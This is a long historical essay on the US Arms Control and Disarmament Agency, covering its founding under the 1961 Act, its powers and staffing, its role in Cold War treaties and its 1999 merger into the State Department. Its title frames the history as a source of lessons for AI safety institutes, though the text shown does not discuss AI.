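# The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as a home for experts, and what its history suggests for AI safety institutes

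## What ACDA was and which experts it was meant to house

The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was an independent government agency that existed from 26 September 1961 to 1 April 1999. President John F. Kennedy signed the law that created it, the Arms Control and Disarmament Act (the 1961 Act), in his first year in office. President Bill Clinton's administration closed it and moved its work into the State Department. ACDA's staff contributed to the main treaties on nuclear testing, on the spread of nuclear weapons and on chemical weapons.

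ACDA's staff did research and paid outside contractors to do more. They advised the president and the secretary of state on which weapons limits to seek. They prepared American delegations for international negotiations, and two of the agency's directors led the American side in talks with the Soviet Union. They also worked on verification, which means checking whether the other parties to a treaty are complying with it. The National Archives' *Records of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (RG 383)*, the official guide to the agency's papers, lists research first among these functions, before negotiation.

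The director had the formal right to advise the president directly, without another department's consent. But in *ACDA*, his short history of the agency, Michael Krepon recalls that it never felt independent when he worked there under President Jimmy Carter. The State Department dwarfed it, the Pentagon and the Department of Energy outmatched it, and it needed State's support and the president's guidance to achieve much.

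### From disarmament to arms control

The agency's name combines two goals that can conflict. Disarmament is the reduction or abolition of weapons, as in a treaty that abolished every nuclear weapon. Arms control limits the number, type, testing or use of weapons, usually under an agreement between rivals who keep their arsenals. For example, two states might keep thousands of warheads but agree to stop testing them in the atmosphere.

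Through most of the 1950s, in Krepon's account, Washington and Moscow traded ritual affirmations of "general and complete disarmament" that neither seriously intended, and nothing came of them. One difficulty was verifying that every country had disarmed. In a disarmed world, a government that had hidden a few dozen bombs could dictate to all the others, so they would want near certainty that nobody had hidden any. Between two states that keep large arsenals, a few dozen hidden bombs change little, so a treaty can survive imperfect inspection.

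Three books published in 1961 set out the theory behind this more modest approach. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote *Strategy and Arms Control*. The international relations scholar Hedley Bull wrote *The Control of the Arms Race*, and Donald Brennan edited a large collection, *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security*. According to Krepon, ACDA's specialists were to put these writers' ideas into practice, with an emphasis on what might be doable.

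*Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the later Soviet-American negotiations, explains how Schelling and Halperin reasoned from the speed of the new missiles. If nuclear war is coming anyway, the side that fires first gains an enormous advantage, because it can destroy many of the other side's weapons before they leave the ground. Both sides know this, so they keep their forces ready to go first or, failing that, to be "a close second". In a crisis, each may then attack only because it expects the other to, which could start a war that neither government wanted.

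The remedy is therefore to make striking first pointless. Suppose two rivals have 100 missiles each, every missile carries one warhead, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying a missile in its silo. An attacker who fires everything destroys 50 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 50, so striking first is foolish. If each missile carries five warheads instead, the attacker can fire 40 missiles with 200 warheads, enough to destroy all 100 of the enemy's silos, and keep 60 missiles in reserve. Both sides now have a strong reason to strike first, even though neither has more missiles.

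Arms control on this theory should therefore favour weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as missiles on submarines, and restrict both weapons suited to a surprise attack and defences against missiles. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the weakened retaliation of a country that had already lost most of its forces, and so might tempt the country that had it to strike first. Schelling and Halperin used "stability" to mean that both sides have more reason to avoid starting a war than to start one, and that this balance of incentives is "reasonably secure against shocks, alarms and perturbations". Later writers call this strategic stability. Critics never stopped attacking its odd implication that each country is safer if its rival's missiles are safe and its own cities are exposed.

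This offers little to someone who wants abolition. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) traces the disagreement to rival beliefs about why wars happen. People who blame arms manufacturers and military lobbies want disarmament to break their power. People who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, and Schelling, Halperin and Bull belong to this group. A third group blames aggressive states and wants agreements that leave peaceful states with the military advantage. The paper uses "arms control" for all three aims, which is broader than the definition above.

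Krepon writes that many opponents of the new agency believed every proposed arms control step led inexorably to disarmament. Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense, warned Congress that the agency could become "a Mecca for a wide variety of screwballs". But most of the specialists its founders had in mind accepted nuclear deterrence and wanted to make it less likely to fail.

*Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) contrasts the logic of the "Cambridge community" of the 1960s with Bull's approach, which considered both the political and technical sides of arms control. In Bull's view, a treaty depends on relations between governments as much as on the properties of missiles.

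### Did the specialists' ideas reach Moscow?

Political scientists have a term for a group like this. An epistemic community, as Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defines it, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act;
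- beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, and so about which policies would help;
- standards for judging whether a claim to knowledge is sound;
- a common policy enterprise, a set of practices directed at those problems.

Two physicists who both understand warheads belong to different communities, despite their shared profession, if they disagree about what causes war. An economist who agrees with one of them about it may belong to that physicist's community.

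Haas argues that such groups gain influence when governments are uncertain how a process works and what will probably follow from each choice. Officials then need someone to explain both, because raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions will not resolve that uncertainty. Nuclear strategy fits this description unusually well, since nobody had any experience of a war between two nuclear powers.

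In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler (1992) argues that leaders based their expectations about nuclear war on theories and models because they had nothing else to go on, and that an American epistemic community supplied the models. The American government then chose the community's ideas as the basis for negotiating with the Soviet Union. The ideas spread to Soviet officials and scientists, and in 1972 the two governments wrote them into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide defences against missiles. Adler describes this as a kind of evolution, in which governments select some of the available ideas, keep them and pass them on. He contrasts this account with structural realism, the theory that the distribution of power among states explains how they behave.

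The community Adler has in mind included physicists who had worked in the wartime laboratories, including those that built the atomic bomb. It also included economists and mathematicians, several of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. Eighteen scientists advised Eisenhower's White House through the President's Science Advisory Committee. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, had been staff director of an official study of how to defend the country. The study convinced him that no defence could protect the American people in a global nuclear war so long as the Soviet Union kept matching the American effort, and he turned to limiting weapons instead. Adler concedes that the community was several factions with common ground against shared rivals, including strategists who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won. Some scientists who hoped for disarmament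 also joined, accepting arms control as a temporary measure.

The ideas spread partly through conversation. In 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would fail against a determined attacker and would set off a race in offensive missiles, and they proposed a treaty to limit them. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped to persuade their government. Many such contacts took place through the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both blocs from the late 1950s.

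It is less certain how much the talks mattered. Kubbig (1998), using sources that nobody had systematically evaluated before, found that Pugwash was historically significant as a place to communicate but that its influence had clear limits. In an exchange with readers about the case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, its author was even more cautious, saying that if the discussions had any effect, it was to make Soviet negotiators willing to propose extensive limits, and that the treaty might have come about without the discussions.

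Cameron (2020) raises a larger objection in *What History Can Teach*, arguing that the search for strategic stability cannot explain the treaties of 1963 to 1972. Both superpowers used the treaties to contain threats to a world they dominated: a West German bomb, the spread of nuclear weapons to regional powers, and growing unrest among their allies and at home. Bull himself observed at the time that the agreements protected the superpowers' joint interest in "the existing distribution of power". If this is right, the specialists supplied language and drafts for a bargain that the two governments wanted for their own reasons.

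The omission of MIRVs from the 1972 agreements supports Cameron's argument. MIRVs are several warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target, and they produce exactly the danger in the arithmetic above. The Interim Agreement, signed alongside the ABM Treaty, capped the number of missile launchers but did not limit MIRVs. Schelling saw that the cap made matters worse, since it held down the number of targets while the warheads multiplied. ACDA's director, Gerard Smith, had argued for limits on MIRVs and lost. *Negotiating Primacy* adds that President Richard Nixon privately doubted the theory of stability through mutual vulnerability, and never used the term in his speeches on the negotiations. The United States also stood to gain from leaving MIRVs unrestricted. By American estimates, the Soviet Union in 1980 kept 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles,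 the kind most exposed to attack, compared with 24 per cent for the United States.

The ABM Treaty is still good evidence for Adler's argument. Restless allies and the cost of the Cold War gave both governments a reason to sign something in 1972, but they do not explain why each promised to leave its own country undefended. That idea offends ordinary military sense, and the specialists had been recommending it since 1961. However, *The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that people who wanted disarmament and people who wanted an American advantage also supported the treaty, alongside believers in stability. The specialists succeeded when others wanted the same result for different reasons, and they lost on MIRVs because they did not have that support.

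### The interagency process

American governments settle such questions through the interagency process, the committees in which departments and the White House work out a common position before the president decides. In ACDA's early years the other main participants in arms control were these:

| Participant | What it brought to the table |
|---|---|
| State Department | Diplomacy, and the views of allies |
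| Defense Department | Control of the weapons, the forces and most of the money |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | The military judgement of the heads of the armed services, which senators wanted to hear before voting on a treaty |
| Atomic Energy Commission | The design, production and testing of warheads (the Department of Energy later took over this work) |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Estimates of Soviet forces, and of whether the United States would detect cheating |
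| White House staff | Control of the agenda and of the papers that reached the president |

If someone proposes a ban on underground nuclear tests, officials from the Atomic Energy Commission may object that new warheads need testing. CIA analysts may doubt that they could tell a small explosion from an earthquake, and the Joint Chiefs may ask what happens if the Soviet Union cheats for two years before anyone notices. Each objection comes with classified evidence, and any of them can narrow or stop the proposal before the president hears of it. A professor with a better method of reading seismic signals can publish it, testify to Congress or call a friend in the White House, but he cannot read the secret estimate he disputes or add an option to the paper on the president's desk. The delegation may already have its instructions by the time he learns what the committee decided.

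Haas argues that an epistemic community's influence lasts to the extent that it consolidates bureaucratic power inside national administrations. ACDA was an attempt to do this by statute, giving the specialists salaries, security clearances and a place in policy discussions.

Having a seat in policy discussions did not guarantee that ACDA's experts would be heard. Krepon writes that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, kept the government's experts busy with tangential analysis while he conducted the real diplomacy in private, without informing ACDA or the secretary of state. Haas draws a similar warning from a study of economists after the Second World War, whose consensus could shape policy only in areas removed from political conflict, and nuclear weapons were seldom such an area.

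### ACDA's life in dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 September 1961 | Kennedy signs the 1961 Act. William Foster becomes director on 6 October. |
| August 1963 | The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground. |
| 1967 | The Outer Space Treaty sets rules for the peaceful use of space. |
| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. |
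| 1972 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, with Smith as lead American negotiator. |
| 1973 | Smith leaves in January. After Nixon's re-election his administration cuts ACDA's budget and influence, and Fred Iklé, a sceptic about arms control, becomes director in July. |
| 1997 | The Clinton administration announces that ACDA will merge into the State Department, while it seeks the Senate's consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention. |
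| 21 October 1998 | The law that abolishes ACDA takes its place on the statute book. |
| 1 April 1999 | ACDA closes and the State Department takes over its work. |

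## Choosing where to put the agency and what powers to give it

By 1961 the American government had tried putting its arms control specialists in an adviser's office in the White House and in a unit inside the State Department. Kennedy had proposed two other designs, first a research institute and then a separate agency with direct access to the president. The four designs differed in who could overrule the specialists and how easily a later president could get rid of them.

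### The four designs

In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower put Harold Stassen, a former governor, in charge of disarmament. Stassen worked from the White House, where an adviser can see the president without any department's permission, and he also led American delegations to disarmament talks in London. Thomas Graham, a lawyer with a long career at ACDA, told a Senate subcommittee that the arrangement worked badly because of serious conflicts between Stassen and the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles (Graham 2008, *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*). Both men dealt with foreign governments in the president's name, and only Eisenhower could settle their disagreements.

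An adviser's post may also disappear when the president who created it leaves. James Goodby worked on the test ban at ACDA from 1961 to 1963. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, he stresses that the agency's founders wanted to concentrate skilled people on arms control for an indefinite time, rather than appoint a "czar" for one complex issue.

Eisenhower's second attempt was the United States Disarmament Administration, which he set up inside the State Department in 1960. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Soviet specialist whom State transferred there, described its origins in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST). Kennedy and other Democrats were saying that the government had huge numbers of people working on war and almost none on peace. Eisenhower wanted an answer before the November election, to help his vice president, Richard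 Nixon. A separate agency would have needed a law, and there was no time to pass one, so he used an executive order.

The unit had the advantage of speed, and it brought State's supporters of a test ban together in one place. But it had only 40 or 50 people, and some of them did not want to be there. Sonnenfeldt thought disarmament was producing little except communiqués, and he resisted the transfer until his superiors told him he had better go. Goodby calls the unit "effectively a bureau of the State Department", and its head had no more claim on the president's time than any other bureau head.

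In March 1960 Kennedy, then a senator running for president, proposed a research institute for arms control. Research was needed because negotiators had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, and Goodby recalls that seismographs might not record a small bomb set off in a large cavern. An institute could work on that problem for years without having to defend a position in the next meeting. But its researchers, like other outside experts, would have had no part in the interagency process.

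The separate agency was the work of John McCloy, a Republican who had served in the War Department and then as American high commissioner in occupied Germany. Kennedy made him his disarmament adviser and asked him to study how the government should organise the work. After five months McCloy recommended a new agency, and Kennedy (1961), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, sent Congress a draft law on 29 June. The letter set out an unusual position for the director:

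- He would work under the direction of both the president and the secretary of state.
- He would have direct access to the president, but would tell the secretary when he used it and what he had advised.
- He would report to the secretary without going through any official in between, and could act in the secretary's name.
- He would attend every meeting of the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, that dealt with disarmament.

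This design combined the adviser's access with the bureau's diplomats and the institute's researchers. Its weakness was that a small agency would have to hold its own against departments many times its size. Goodby thinks it could do so only if the president was ready to protect its right to give independent advice and its own leaders resisted pressure to conform.

### The case made to Congress in August 1961

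At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings on 14 to 16 August, McCloy told the senators, in Graham's paraphrase, that the subject was too important to be "buried in the State Department". Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, supported the bill, though he might have been expected to defend his department's territory. He testified that disarmament involved technical, scientific and military problems that in many instances "reach beyond the operational functions the Department is designed to handle".

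Rusk's argument was about competence, but Graham gives a different reason for keeping the agency out of State, which he calls the fundamental one. State's main task is to foster good relations with other countries, and arms control often requires American officials to damage those relations. If the United States presses Pakistan about its nuclear programme, or accuses Russia of violating a treaty, relations with that country get worse, and the State Department bureau responsible for it will often object. Graham says that good short-term relations most often take priority.

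The two arguments lead to different remedies. If the State Department only lacked scientists, it could hire some. If its officials had a standing reason to prefer good relations, more scientists would not help, because the secretary would settle the disagreement inside the department and the president might never hear of it. An agency outside the department could take its own recommendation to the president, who could then choose between it and State's.

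Nine years after ACDA closed, Graham was defending an agency to which he had given much of his working life. But he has a strong example in the non-proliferation treaty, which ACDA promoted in the 1960s over the opposition of State, which was pressing for a nuclear force shared with NATO allies. The conflict of interest he describes also arises when diplomats do their jobs properly, for instance by protecting relations with Pakistan, so appointing better diplomats would not solve the problem.

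Some supporters of the bill worried instead about poor coordination. Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, told the Senate in *Creation of U.S. Agency for Arms Control and Disarmament* (Muskie, 1961) that American agencies had gone into negotiations without agreeing on a policy, so that the country "often appeared indecisive". He wanted one body to coordinate them, under the direction of the secretary of state. On this view, an agency free to contradict the secretary might make the problem worse. The bill's supporters therefore agreed that the government needed an agency, but not on how independent it should be.

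The administration also called the deputy secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several officials who had served Eisenhower, and McCloy produced a letter of support from Eisenhower. The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described this as a "truly astonishing array." The FAS chairman, the physicist John Toll, testified in favor of an independent agency with adequate research facilities. He pointed out that the government was spending 20 times as much each year on eliminating cancer as it planned to spend on the agency's first work.

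Robert Lovett's warning about "screwballs" came in the same proceedings. Krepon presents it as testimony against creating ACDA, but FAS lists Lovett among the administration's supporting witnesses. His words fit a worried supporter better than an opponent, since he was giving advice about whom to hire when he said it would be "a great pity" to launch the agency and see it become known as "a sort of bureau of beatniks". He later joined the agency's advisory committee.

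### How the House and Senate bills differed

McCloy's staff did most of the persuading. FAS (1961) reports that they went from office to office until they had talked to every important member of Congress, and that they kept a "book" on almost every one, as a baseball manager does on the other team's hitters. Kennedy gave little direct help at first, but in midsummer he told Democratic leaders that the bill had to pass.

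On 8 September Senator Barry Goldwater, a conservative Republican from Arizona, moved to strip the agency of its authority to conduct, support or coordinate studies on disarmament. Voteview's *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 177* (1961) records that he lost by only 43 votes to 46. If two senators had changed sides, the Senate would have removed the agency's research power. The Senate passed the bill the same day by 73 to 14, and the House passed its own version by 290 to 54 on 19 September. There was more doubt than these large majorities suggest, since at least 29 of the senators who voted to remove the research power did not vote against the bill.

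The House and Senate had approved different versions of the agency. A conference committee of members from both houses settled the differences in a few days.

| | Name | Who would run it | Relation to the secretary of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's draft | United States Disarmament Agency for World Peace and Security | A director | Under the direction of the president and the secretary |
| House bill | United States Arms Control Agency | A director | Independent "in important respects", with a special and close relationship to the secretary |
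| Senate bill | United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency for World Peace and Security | An under secretary of state | Under the secretary's supervision and direction |
| The 1961 Act | United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | A director | Principal adviser to the secretary and the president, with primary responsibility "under the direction of the Secretary of State" |

The agency's name was part of the bargain. Sonnenfeldt recalled that some members of Congress thought the whole disarmament business "kooky" and feared it might lead the United States to disarm alone. They wanted "arms control" in the title, and the final name included both goals.

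The Senate gave up its plan to put an under secretary in charge of the agency. Graham writes that the House version prevailed, and FAS told its readers that the agency had kept its "quasi-independent status", but the final wording was weaker than Kennedy's draft. Kennedy had asked for a director under both the president and the secretary, while the Act's sentence on the director's main responsibility puts him under the secretary alone.

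### What the 1961 Act provided

The U.S. *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961) opened with a grand purpose, "a new agency of peace" that would look toward "ultimate world disarmament". The next paragraph required arms control policy to be consistent with national security policy as a whole. The Act's definitions gave "arms control" and "disarmament" the same meaning, which covered everything from inspecting weapons to eliminating them. Members of Congress could therefore vote for the bill without choosing between the two goals.

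Section 22 made the director the principal adviser to both the secretary of state and the president. Koplow, in *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments*, reports that people called this the "dual hat". The idea was that the director would argue for arms control at the highest level without straying too far from the secretary's leadership in diplomacy. The rest of the statute divided his work between the two masters:

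| Power | Section | Who stood over the director |
|---|---|---|
| Primary responsibility for arms control within the government | 22 | The secretary of state |
| Setting up bureaus and offices | 25 | The secretary of state |
| Research | 31 | The president |
| Recommending policy | 33 | Neither; the director prepared recommendations for both |
| Negotiating with other countries | 34 | The secretary of state |
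| Disputes with other agencies | 35 | The president |

If the director wanted to offer Moscow a ban on some weapon and the secretary of state thought the offer would upset an ally, the director, as principal adviser, could tell the president that the secretary was wrong. But he could not put the offer to a Soviet diplomat himself, because he negotiated under the secretary's direction. If the president was not persuaded, or did not want to overrule the secretary, the offer would not be made.

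Even the right to be heard was less secure than Kennedy's letter suggested. The Act does not mention "direct access" or a seat at National Security Council meetings, which Kennedy had described only as something he intended. Section 35 allowed the president to set up procedures for hearing the director's side of major disputes, but did not require him to. It named the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the space agency as parties to consult, but included State only under "other affected Government agencies". Kennedy issued an order on interagency coordination in August 1962. A successor who wanted to hear less from the director could change such arrangements without asking Congress. ACDA's officials remembered this in 1997, when they insisted on a guaranteed seat at National Security Council meetings before agreeing to a merger.

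Section 31, on research, is the longest statement of what the agency was for. It required the director to build up "theoretical and practical knowledge concerning disarmament" and listed 13 subjects, including ways to detect weapons tests, the use of national budgets and industrial statistics to estimate other countries' arms spending, the training of inspectors, the danger of war by accident, and the effect of disarmament on industry. The director could pay universities and companies to do the work. He was also to coordinate other agencies' research on the subject, which gave him some claim to know what the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission were studying.

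Section 26 allowed the president to appoint, with the Senate's consent, a General Advisory Committee of up to 15 outsiders to advise the director. The committee had to meet at least twice a year and could also advise the president and the secretary of state. Sonnenfeldt remembered it as Congress's idea, meant to keep the agency from filling up with "peaceniks". McCloy became its first head.

**Security clearances.** FAS had complained in September that the bill would require the FBI to investigate everyone on the agency's payroll before they started work. Under the final version of section 45, the Civil Service Commission made the first investigation, and the FBI took over only if there were signs of a security risk or doubtful loyalty. The director made the final decision, but his standards had to be at least as high as those of the strictest government agency. The conference committee noted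 that such investigations often cost as much as $800 a person and took two to nine months.

Under a separate rule, the Atomic Energy Commission had to approve each person who saw secret data about nuclear weapons, including ACDA's director, and had to be satisfied with ACDA's security procedures. According to Goodby, the commission had never liked a comprehensive test ban, yet it decided which of ACDA's experts could see some of the evidence they needed to argue with the commission.

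Section 33 of the Act barred anyone from using "this or any other law" to commit the United States to disarm, or to reduce or limit its forces, except through a treaty or a further act of Congress. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and an act needs a majority in both houses. Koplow explains that Congress wanted to prevent a president from making such agreements on his own authority. The clause gave sceptics a say over every future limit on American weapons, which made it easier for them to accept an agency whose job was to propose such limits. Koplow also describes a promise that the Act would not restrict private gun ownership, which Congress added only in 1963.

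Section 49 of the Act authorised no more than $10 million for ACDA, and by June 1963 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1963) was recommending another $20 million for the fiscal years 1964 and 1965. Koplow lists permanence among the founders' aims, alongside focus, independence and small size. The agency was legally permanent, but it had to return to Congress for new spending authority, and each new bill gave its opponents a chance to amend the Act.

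### Republicans as founders and first directors

At the signing ceremony in New York, Kennedy named William Foster, a former industrialist who had been deputy secretary of defense, as director. He told the audience that Foster was a Republican and that his appointment showed the "bipartisan, national concern" for the effort (*Remarks in New York City Upon Signing Bill*). Sonnenfeldt said that with Foster as director and McCloy heading the advisory committee, Kennedy could tell doubtful Republicans that he had "two tough guys in this arms control business".

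Krepon agrees that the choice was deliberate and meant to place the agency within the mainstream. He sees Gerard Smith, who succeeded Foster in 1969, as part of the same pattern. Democrats who favoured arms control were going to support the agency anyway. The agency had to convince people who suspected its staff of wanting to disarm the country, and a former Pentagon official could answer them better than a scientist who had campaigned against the bomb. McCloy had already presented his case to the Senate Republican Policy Committee, which FAS called an "extraordinary step".

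Men chosen to reassure sceptics might have done little else, but Goodby describes Foster as determined that the new agency should take charge of the test ban negotiations. Still, the protection came from Foster and McCloy personally, and the statute did not require later presidents to find directors like them. Koplow and Graham, who both admire the agency, agree that its influence depended on the director's personal relations with the president and the secretary of state.

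### Later amendments

Congress amended the Act many times, usually when it renewed the agency's funding. In 1961 it had written in the opening section that the agency "must be able" to carry out its functions. According to the notes in the U.S. Code (2010), a law of 29 November 1975 made a small change to this section, giving the agency "the authority, under the direction of the President and the Secretary of State", to carry them out. This restored to the Act the joint direction that Kennedy had asked for, though it would have mattered most in section 22.

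In 1975 Congress also introduced a more ambitious measure, the arms control impact statement. ACDA was to lead the drafting of these reports on how major American weapons programmes would affect international arms races. A good statement on MIRVs, the multiple warheads that ACDA had failed to limit in 1972, could have explained their danger to members of Congress while they were still deciding whether to fund the warheads.

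The procedure worked against frank statements of that kind. ACDA led the drafting but did not control it, because the statements came out of an interagency process in which the Pentagon could defend its own weapons. An unfavourable statement also did not stop a programme. Koplow says that ACDA's mandatory reports to Congress, a group that includes the impact statements, "sometimes influenced national policy", but he does not name a weapon that Congress cancelled or changed because of an impact statement. This evidence suggests that the statements gave ACDA a reason to ask questions about weapons programmes but little power to change them.

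The revision of 30 April 1994 was an attempt to adapt the agency to a world without the Soviet Union. It added nonproliferation (stopping more countries from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons) to the agency's functions and moved negotiation ahead of research in the list. The notes in the U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* also show a Scientific and Policy Advisory Committee in the section that once provided for the General Advisory Committee.

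ACDA had successes after the revision, notably the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the negotiation of a comprehensive test ban. Graham attributes them largely to the agency's independence and its director's ability to take controversial issues to the president, both of which dated from 1961. The new wording did not protect the agency, and Congress passed the law abolishing it four and a half years later.

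## Recruiting specialists and keeping them

The 1961 Act let ACDA's director, William Foster, set up bureaus. His first diplomats came from Eisenhower's Disarmament Administration, a State Department unit that became ACDA's negotiating staff. Goodby names Ronald Spiers, Vincent Baker, Lawrence Weiler and William Gehron among them, and says the transfer took most of the test ban's supporters out of State. ACDA gained officials who already knew the negotiations, but State had fewer people left to argue for a test ban in its own meetings.

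The State Department had no team of scientists who could judge the seismic evidence, so ACDA recruited one. ACDA also needed lawyers, economists and officers who knew how armies operate, though it had fewer than 200 permanent posts.

### What the bureaus did

In the 1960s ACDA had four bureaus and an office of lawyers. Jacob Beam, an ambassador who specialised in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, ran the International Relations Bureau. His staff drafted proposals and then persuaded the other departments to accept them.

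Frank Long, a chemist from Cornell University, headed the Science and Technology Bureau. The bureau's hardest problem was that an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating might be too intrusive for any government to accept. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's own history of the Johnson years, much of the scientific research therefore tried to replace inspectors with unmanned sensors. A sensor in a foreign plant is useless if the owners can make it give false readings, so the agency also worked on making the equipment tamperproof.

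The Weapons Evaluation and Control Bureau ran field tests of inspection. They began as a joint venture with the Pentagon, Project CLOUD GAP, because only the Pentagon had the bases, troops and aircraft to inspect. In the first test, from October 1963 to March 1964, four-man teams tried to count the armoured vehicles at Fort Hood in Texas. In the summer of 1967, inspectors watched the destruction of nuclear weapons at four Atomic Energy Commission plants. ACDA wanted to know whether the procedure would convince inspectors that the weapons were real, and which secrets it would reveal. That September, Congress forced the Pentagon to withdraw from the project. The bureau took over the tests, and ACDA had to pay the Pentagon for its help, including the wages of the military staff.

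The Economics Bureau had three divisions with little in common. Economists in the first studied what would happen to American industries and towns if defence spending fell. They helped write a July 1965 government report that concluded disarmament need not cause a slump, but by then the Vietnam War was pushing defence spending up. The second division collected figures on the arms trade and world military spending. It also tried to use Soviet economic statistics to check treaty compliance, an idea that ACDA's own sensor specialists doubted. In the third, psychologists and other behavioural scientists studied the causes of aggression, and many colleagues could not see what this had to do with arms control.

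The general counsel, George Bunn, had drafted the 1961 Act under McCloy's direction, as his son Matthew recalled in a comment on Krepon's article. Bunn's office drafted treaties and examined whether they would work under domestic law. For example, it paid Columbia University to study how the Constitution and American statutes would limit international inspectors' access to American territory.

### How small the agency was

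The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compiled staff figures for selected years in *Information On ACDA's Personnel And Budget Levels And Related Matters* (1983). The last column covers people on loan to ACDA from other departments, including military officers and Foreign Service diplomats.

| Fiscal year | Permanent posts | Permanent staff at year end | Places for staff on loan |
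|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 184 | 170 | 79 |
| 1969 | 189 | 156 | 79 |
| 1973 | 174 | 141 | 70 |
| 1974 | 156 | 156 | 35 |
| 1979 | 199 | 199 | 52 |
| 1983 | 159 | 146 (on 1 September) | 32 |

The number of positions for staff on loan halved between 1973 and 1974, after Nixon's administration turned against the agency. Permanent posts recovered by 1979, but in these figures the loan positions never returned to their 1960s level. In the mid-1990s, The Christian Science Monitor's *Fund Arms Control* put the whole agency at 250 people and called it "tiny".

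The budget followed a similar path. It reached about $10 million in fiscal year 1966, fell to about $8 million in 1974 and passed $18 million in 1981, according to GAO's *Efforts To Improve Management Practices And Increase Resources* (1984). American consumer prices nearly tripled between 1966 and 1981, so the 1981 budget bought less than the 1966 budget had.

Goodby describes ACDA's staff as a tiny fraction of those at State, Defense and the other agencies in the interagency process. The difference mattered most in committee work. By 1983 ACDA had 146 permanent employees, including secretaries and clerks, and took part in more than 20 interagency groups and about as many working groups beneath them. The bureaus told GAO that they had trouble staffing negotiating delegations and the Washington work that supported them. The head of verification said he could not ensure that his staff gave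 every arms control issue proper attention.

### Buying expertise from universities and companies

ACDA made up for its small size by paying outsiders to do research. In fiscal year 1966 it spent almost $6 million on research contracts, 58 per cent of its budget. A company that had already studied missile production for the Pentagon could tell ACDA how to verify a limit on production without collecting the data again. According to the agency's own history, its technical research would otherwise have been prohibitively expensive.

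The arrangement left ACDA dependent on the departments it might have to contradict. Contractors needed permission to use the data, and in at least one case getting it took more than two years. ACDA's economists also wanted detailed information on American weapons systems so they could make their own estimates of how much money a treaty would save, but the Pentagon refused to provide it.

Universities did much of the political and legal research, and its value was harder to prove. In 1968 Senator William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, criticised a University of Wisconsin study of how Soviet law would affect inspections. He later admitted that he had read only a summary and had no time for the full 386-page report. His own committee had used parts of the study as background when it considered the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A Johns Hopkins University study helped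 the International Atomic Energy Agency draft inspection procedures for plants that process nuclear material. ACDA presented both studies as successes in its own history, but it conceded there that some projects had produced "marginal results".

Members of Congress complained that ACDA was subsidising universities, and the agency planned to move more research in-house. Spending on outside research fell to about $1 million in fiscal year 1975. The budget for it recovered to about $3.8 million in 1980, then dropped to $1.15 million in 1983, which GAO estimated was worth less than $950,000 in 1980 prices. Research was one of the few parts of the budget that a director could cut quickly, and more than once ACDA used the money to avoid losing staff, as its director told a congressional committee in 1978.

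ACDA held research funds in reserve in case it ran short elsewhere, and in fiscal year 1978 it committed 64 per cent of them in the final month. GAO's *Coordination Of Federal Arms Control Research Program To Be Improved* (1980) reports that, according to staff, uncertainty about funding reduced the number of outsiders willing to bid for contracts. In fiscal year 1979, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the second strategic arms treaty, ACDA's International Security Programs Bureau awarded only $125,000 for outside research, all of it for technical support of the treaty talks.

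Besides producing reports, contracts gave physicists and professors of Soviet law a reason to work on ACDA's questions, and let the agency's staff find out early what the best outside people thought. When the contracts dried up, those people could still work on arms control, but for someone else. Private foundations paid for a good deal of academic work in the 1970s and 1980s. Other departments ran research that may have cost tens of millions of dollars a year, by GAO's rough estimate. ACDA was supposed to coordinate this research but could not say how large it was. The Pentagon objected that most of its relevant projects served its own planning and were not ACDA's concern.

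The agency later had too few supporters among outside experts. Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in the 1990s, recalls in ADST's *ACDA, USIA Merger into State End of an Era* (2016) that even "the Democrats and the think tanks" had come to believe its time had passed. The end of the Cold War was an obvious reason to think so, and lost contracts may have had little to do with it. Still, people working with ACDA on a current project would have had more reason to defend it.

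### Permanent staff or officers on loan

ACDA needed people who would stay for decades and people who knew how the Pentagon and the embassies worked, but few people met both needs. Officers on loan brought contacts and recent experience. Thomas Pickering, a junior Foreign Service officer in Beam's bureau, helped draft the test ban treaties and later became one of the country's most distinguished diplomats. He could spend a few years at ACDA without hurting his career because he had a large service to return to.

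Staff on loan, however, left just as they became useful. Between late April and 1 September 1983, three military officers and five Foreign Service officers left on normal rotation, equal to a quarter of that year's places for staff on loan. An officer whose next promotion depends on the Army or the State Department may also hesitate to oppose that employer in an interagency meeting.

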